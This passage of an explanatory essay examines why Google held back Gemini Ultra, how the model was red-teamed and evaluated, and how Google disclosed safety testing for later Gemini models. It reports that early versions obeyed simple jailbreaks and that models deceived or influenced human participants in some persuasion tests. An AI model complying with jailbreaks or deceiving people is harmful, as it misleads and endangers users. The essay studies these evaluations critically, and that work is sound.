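The document about opt-outs dates from eight months after the launch and concerns later models, so it cannot show what Google used to train Gemini 1.0. It does show that a phrase like "web documents" can leave out important details, including whether publishers had agreed and which parts of Google their refusal covered. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) declined to require Google to give publishers more control over its use of their content because he found no connection between that demand and the company's illegal conduct.

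## Why Gemini Ultra was held back

When reporters asked Collins about the delay, he said that more advanced models take longer to test, according to CNBC. He added that Gemini had "the most comprehensive safety evaluations" of any Google model.

The second remark was a prepared line, since Pichai and Hassabis used the same words in the launch announcement. Fortune (2025) reported that Google used almost the same phrase for Gemini 3 two years later. The claim was probably true both times, because a company that keeps adding tests will usually have tested its newest model most widely. But it compares each model only with Google's older ones and doesn't show whether the testing was enough.

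Hassabis explained more fully in his part of the announcement that Google was completing "extensive trust and safety checks" on Ultra. These included red-teaming by outside parties, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully so that its developers can fix the faults. Google was also refining Ultra through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and a separate program learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the model to give answers that the program scores highly.

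So Google was still changing Ultra as well as testing it. In the remarks that reporters printed, Collins mentioned only the testing.

### What the checks could find

*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains how Google DeepMind decides what to test. The company's staff try to foresee harms and also monitor incidents involving AI systems already in use. Most of the results for Ultra appeared in a later edition of the technical report, *Gemini*.

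One check used Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of 100,000 prompts that the Allen Institute for AI collected from the web. The model continues each prompt, and software scores the continuation for abusive language. Google used 10,000 of the harmless prompts to see whether the model became abusive without provocation, although Popular Science described the set as problematic inputs for assessing political and demographic bias. The average toxicity score stayed at around 6% during training, which doesn't mean that 6% of the continuations were abusive. The test doesn't measure whether a finished chatbot would help someone who asked for dangerous instructions.

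Google tested for bias with questions built around harmful stereotypes. On one set, scored from -1 (countering stereotypes) to 1 (reinforcing them), the average was close to zero. An average near zero can hide biases that cancel out, and Google's researchers warned that large models now score close to 99% accuracy on most such tests, which leaves little to measure.

Google also built safety classifiers, programs that label content such as violence or negative stereotypes so it can be filtered out. The classifiers protect users but do not test the model, and the announcement gave no error rates for them. Google ran its content tests on the developers' models without the filters to see how the models behaved on their own.

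Those tests showed that early models, given hostile images and questions, could write captions that broke Google's rules. Safety training on text alone did not work for prompts that combined text and images, so Google had to create new training examples. This supports Collins's explanation well, because a model can fail differently on each kind of input it accepts, so each kind needs its own tests. Pro had the same weakness, but in Bard it took only text prompts at first.

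The announcement also mentioned research into cyber-offence, persuasion and autonomy. Google later published a summary of these tests and some related ones.

| Risk | What the testers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Set hacking puzzles and asked the models to find security flaws in code | Ultra solved various entry-level puzzles but struggled with longer ones; accuracy at finding flaws was "notably low" |
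| Persuasion and deception | Had the models talk one-to-one with human participants | The models deceived or influenced people in some cases; results were mixed overall |
| Autonomy | Gave the models tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves | The models were not close to succeeding on most tasks |
| Situational awareness | Gave the models an incentive to examine and alter the computer systems around them | Without hints, the models generally missed the opportunity |
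| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Asked 50 hostile questions on each of the last three subjects, with experts judging the answers, and over 360 questions on chemical hazards | The models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm |

These results suggest that Ultra was not capable enough to be very dangerous, though the persuasion result is less reassuring than the others. The summary gives almost no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close any result came to a level that would worry Google.

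Google's red team attacked a version of Ultra from December 2023. Its members played attackers of different abilities, from a determined person with no advanced coding skills to someone able to retrain the model. Early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and complied with requests promoting violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google reported using this finding to fix later versions. A second exercise found weaknesses across several areas of Google's content rules even under mild pressure, and more attacks succeeded under strong pressure. Google was still working on these weaknesses when it published the report.

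Outside groups also tested a December 2023 version over "a number of weeks". They had black-box access, so they could send prompts and read the answers but not inspect the model's parameters. They also had no access to its training data or to the version from before safety training. Groups that connected their own software could turn some safety filters down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with the filters on, as users would have them.

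This access was enough to find harmful answers that a user might get. It was less suited to finding abilities that safety training had hidden but not removed, or to learning what an attacker could do with a stolen copy of the model. To Google's credit, the groups designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently, but the technical report does not name them or include their findings.

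Google also tested Gemini Advanced less formally, by giving people early access. It collected feedback from 120 heavy users, influential people and experts, and an outside company recruited another 50 heavy users. Inside Google, 164 testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, an average of only eight or nine each. Tens of thousands of other employees produced about 100,000 queries or conversations in the first 14 hours of an internal trial. Use on this scale is good for finding common faults, but finding rare and dangerous ones is more likely to require specialists.

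### The White House commitment

Fung and Thorbecke linked Ultra's outside testing to a commitment Google had made to the Biden administration that summer. Seven companies made voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for major public releases, covering weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and risks to society such as discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on their safety tests, including the results of adversarial testing.

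However, the commitments that mention particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that these commitments would therefore not cover a model no more capable than GPT-4.

This matches how Google released Gemini. Google said that Ultra outperformed GPT-4, so by its own account the commitment to outside red-teaming applied. It claimed only that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5, so it could release Pro immediately without breaking the commitment. Ultra's lead over GPT-4 on text was slight, and if Google had described the two models as equals, it could have argued that Ultra was exempt too.

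The commitment explains why Ultra needed outside testing, but it set no minimum period, so it does not explain why the public had to wait until February. It also did not stop Google from testing Pro, which went through many of the same internal checks. The press reports do not quote Collins citing the commitment as a reason for the delay.

### The UK's AI Safety Institute

The British government also wanted to test new models. After its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several companies, including Google, agreed to let its new AI Safety Institute test their models. In *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, Gale (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that by February the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults.

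Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* cited Ultra as an example of an unreleased model the institute was testing. It quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that companies had agreed "governments should test their models before they are released".

Gale's article appeared on 8 February, the day Google released Ultra, and it is unclear whether the institute had finished testing the model by then. The institute, UK AISI, later wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment, but did not name it. That model may have been Ultra, in which case government testing could have added to the wait, which would fit what Collins said.

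### Other explanations for the delay

According to SiliconANGLE, two anonymous sources told The Information that the delay was due to unreliable answers to non-English queries. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, accepted this explanation and added concerns about safety and readiness. He told SiliconANGLE that Google did not want "another fiasco of Bard".

Language problems are a weak explanation for holding Ultra until February, though they could have made Google postpone its launch events. Google released Pro in Bard in English first, and it could have done the same with Ultra. It did improve its support for other languages in the meantime. Hsiao (2024) announced in February that people could use the chatbot with Pro in more than 40 languages. According to *Gemini*, raters in five of those languages preferred its answers to those of the old Bard.

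There is better evidence that Ultra was unfinished. Android Central's *Google's Gemini ChatGPT competitor reportedly won't be ready until 'early 2024'* relayed a report that Google had polished the smaller versions but was still working on the main one. Hassabis confirmed part of this when he wrote that Google was still refining Ultra. He also told Platformer that "we're kind of in beta" and that the tests were partly meant to find other ways to fine-tune the model.

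Ultra was still being tuned, which is compatible with Collins's answer because testing and tuning are hard to separate. When testers find a harmful response, engineers train the model to avoid it, and the testers have to check the new version. Still, "testing takes longer" wrongly suggests that the model was finished and waiting for approval.

Competition explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the delay in releasing Ultra. Thurai thought Google could not risk falling behind while OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business were making large announcements. Google could publish Ultra's scores in December, without letting the public use it, by announcing the whole family together. This is compatible with Collins's account, because Google could have announced Ultra early for commercial reasons and delayed its release for safety reasons.

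Google may also have needed time to build the product around Ultra. It released the model on the same day that it renamed Bard, launched a phone app and began selling a new subscription. Nobody at Google appears to have given this as a reason, but the timing suggests that the release date may not have depended only on when the safety checks ended.

### What Google disclosed after the release

Gemini Advanced cost $20 a month, including two terabytes of storage, after a free two-month trial. Liedtke (2024), in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini*, reported that Google said its new products had been extensively tested.

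The technical report largely supports Collins's explanation and is the best evidence for it. Google's red team and the outside groups both worked on versions of Ultra from December, so there was still testing to do after the launch.

The report gives much less information about how safe Ultra was when testing ended. It describes "sequential improvement over time" in how often models broke Google's content rules but does not give the rates. Ultra and Pro had similar safety profiles on text, and both needed particular improvement on medical advice and harassment. On video, the models' weakest areas were hate and dangerous content. The models also sometimes made unsupported guesses about people in pictures and videos, and some of the guesses about people in videos reinforced stereotypes.

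The similarity between Ultra and Pro suggests that Ultra's greater ability had not made it much more likely to break the rules in ordinary text. Google could not have known this without testing Ultra, so the result does not mean the wait was pointless. Google had promised in December that further details of its safety work were "coming soon", but it only partly kept that promise.

### How Google released later models

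In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported that critics considered this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group, records Google's explanation that it considered the release "experimental". Google had limited Ultra's experimental stage to selected users.

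Google published a six-page model card, a document about a model's abilities and testing, about three weeks after releasing the Gemini 2.5 Pro preview. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its safety information "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and the company promised a fuller report with the final version. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) presents this as normal policy, with one detailed report per model family after general release. The public can therefore use a preview before the full safety evidence is available.

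According to PauseAI, the first version of the card did not mention outside testing, and a revision on 28 April mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments" in an August letter. Google told TIME it had shared the model with the UK institute, but TIME reported that the institute did not have access before the release.

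Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. It released the model in November 2025 and, in the same month, published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate safety report, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The safety report defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and earlier alert thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber-attacks but none of the critical levels. It solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set and none of the 13 in a newer set.

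Unlike with Ultra, readers could therefore see which results would have worried Google. The outside testers, again anonymous in the safety report, had tested a slightly earlier version of the model. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who tested its models, including Gemini 3.

The release of Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 was more like Ultra's. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with leading abilities in cybersecurity. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it at first, while Google gathered feedback and improved its safeguards. This time an independent evaluator, Artificial Analysis, had already tested the model and ranked it first on its index, so the public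 did not have to rely on Google's scores alone. Google opened Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), 13 days after unveiling it, compared with 64 days for Ultra.
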